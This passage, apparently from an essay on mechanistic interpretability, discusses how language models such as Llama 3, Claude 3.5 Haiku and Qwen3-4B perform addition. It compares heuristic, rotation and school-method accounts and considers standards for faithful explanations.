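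The 2026 paper by Naganna and colleagues extends the heuristics account to word problems and computer code. In three Llama 3 models, many of the same neurons mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This fixed more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. A failure in one format is therefore often due to different activity in the same neurons rather than a separate set of rules.

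Researchers still disagree about whether the process counts as an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' errors with the reliability of an algorithm. But a network that adds by rotation would also make errors if its dials were noisy, so errors don't rule out an algorithm. A large number of neurons doesn't rule one out either, because a network might need many of them to carry out one rotation. The clearest evidence for rotation would be a step that adds the angles for any pair of numbers, which researchers haven't found. Evidence that the network had learned separate rules for different ranges, with no common formula behind them, would favour heuristics.

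Different networks may also use different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes networks that learned addition from scratch. When the answer fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and the networks' representations of numbers varied with the training procedure. When the answer needed several tokens, each representing up to three digits, the networks had to work out remainders after division by 1,000, which produced circular representations. Confirming an account in Llama therefore does not confirm it in Claude. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

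### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness, like a surrogate's fidelity, concerns only outputs. An explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's activity at each layer for a given range of inputs.

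They argue that such a standard makes sense because a network's internal structure contains an explanation of its behaviour. They call the idealised version of this explanation the *ur-explanation*, and it is what researchers are trying to extract, not just a story that fits the outputs. They hold that each network has only one, but allow that it may be uninteresting, because the network may have memorised answers or relied on a collection of faulty heuristics.

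Several partial accounts can be compatible with a single underlying explanation. One could correctly describe how a network represents numbers, while another correctly describes which neurons raise the logit of 95. They would conflict only if they made incompatible claims about the same states or about the effects of changing them.

However, the definition needs a rule for comparing an account with the network. For example, researchers have to specify which activity values count as matching "the sum is near 92". Causal abstraction supplies such rules, but it also shows that a sufficiently complicated rule can make almost any account match the network.

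Matching activity is not enough either, because a replacement model that matches the original may still respond differently when researchers change a feature. The replacement model for Claude matches the original's activity exactly on a given prompt, but only because it includes error terms. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example of a different response from a question about capital cities. In a more detailed replacement model, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced one another over several layers. Their usual version combined the Copenhagen features in the first layer, which hid this interaction.

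Ayonrinde and Jaburi emphasise compression as an explanatory virtue, a quality that makes one explanation better than another. A compressed explanation is a shorter description from which someone could reproduce or predict the data. They add that brevity is not enough, since a compressed computer file may give nobody any understanding. They also require mechanistic explanations to be causal and falsifiable. Their full discussion of explanatory virtues is in a companion paper.

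The rotation account is shorter. It describes a number with nine quantities, while the heuristics account of Llama uses 3,200 neurons for each operation. But the heuristics account gives more specific predictions about what will happen when researchers switch off particular neurons. Researchers have reason to prefer rotation when they want to know why networks can handle so many sums with one representation, and the heuristics when they are trying to repair an error in one range of answers.

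### Whether the school method explains the successes

The school method partly describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Claude finds the last digit using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, much as a child memorises that 6 + 9 is 15. The carry and the separate addition of the tens have no known counterpart in Claude. The school method therefore helps to explain why Claude's answer ends in 5, but not how Claude finds the tens digit, 9.

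The fact that 36 + 59 is 95, together with Claude's training, explains why Claude succeeds. Training rewards a model for predicting text in which most sums are presumably correct. One could reply that the school method also explains this success, even if its steps never occur, because it shows why 95 is the correct answer. But replacing it with any other correct method, such as counting up 59 steps from 36, would leave the explanation unchanged, so by Strevens's standard, carrying is not a difference-maker.

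The school method may describe other networks more accurately. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. Whether a network can line up digits depends partly on its tokens. Llama 3 8B receives a number such as 347 as a single token, while some other models receive each digit separately. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the heuristics they found might not occur in models that receive digits separately.

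Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found signs of carrying in Qwen3-4B when it added three ten-digit numbers. As the network wrote each digit, they could decode from its activity both the total of the digits in that column and the amount carried into it. They used the decoded values to detect and correct many of the network's errors, although the network itself may not use them.

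Unlike a child using the school method, Qwen writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous "carry potential" and rounds it down. For the tens in 36 + 59, the potential is (6 + 9) ÷ 10 = 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1. For 36 + 54 it is exactly 1, so a slight underestimate would lose the carry and change the answer from 90 to 80. The school method gives no reason to expect more errors with 6 + 4 than with 6 + 9. In their experiments, Qwen's errors were concentrated near the values where the rounded carry changes, as the continuous model predicts.
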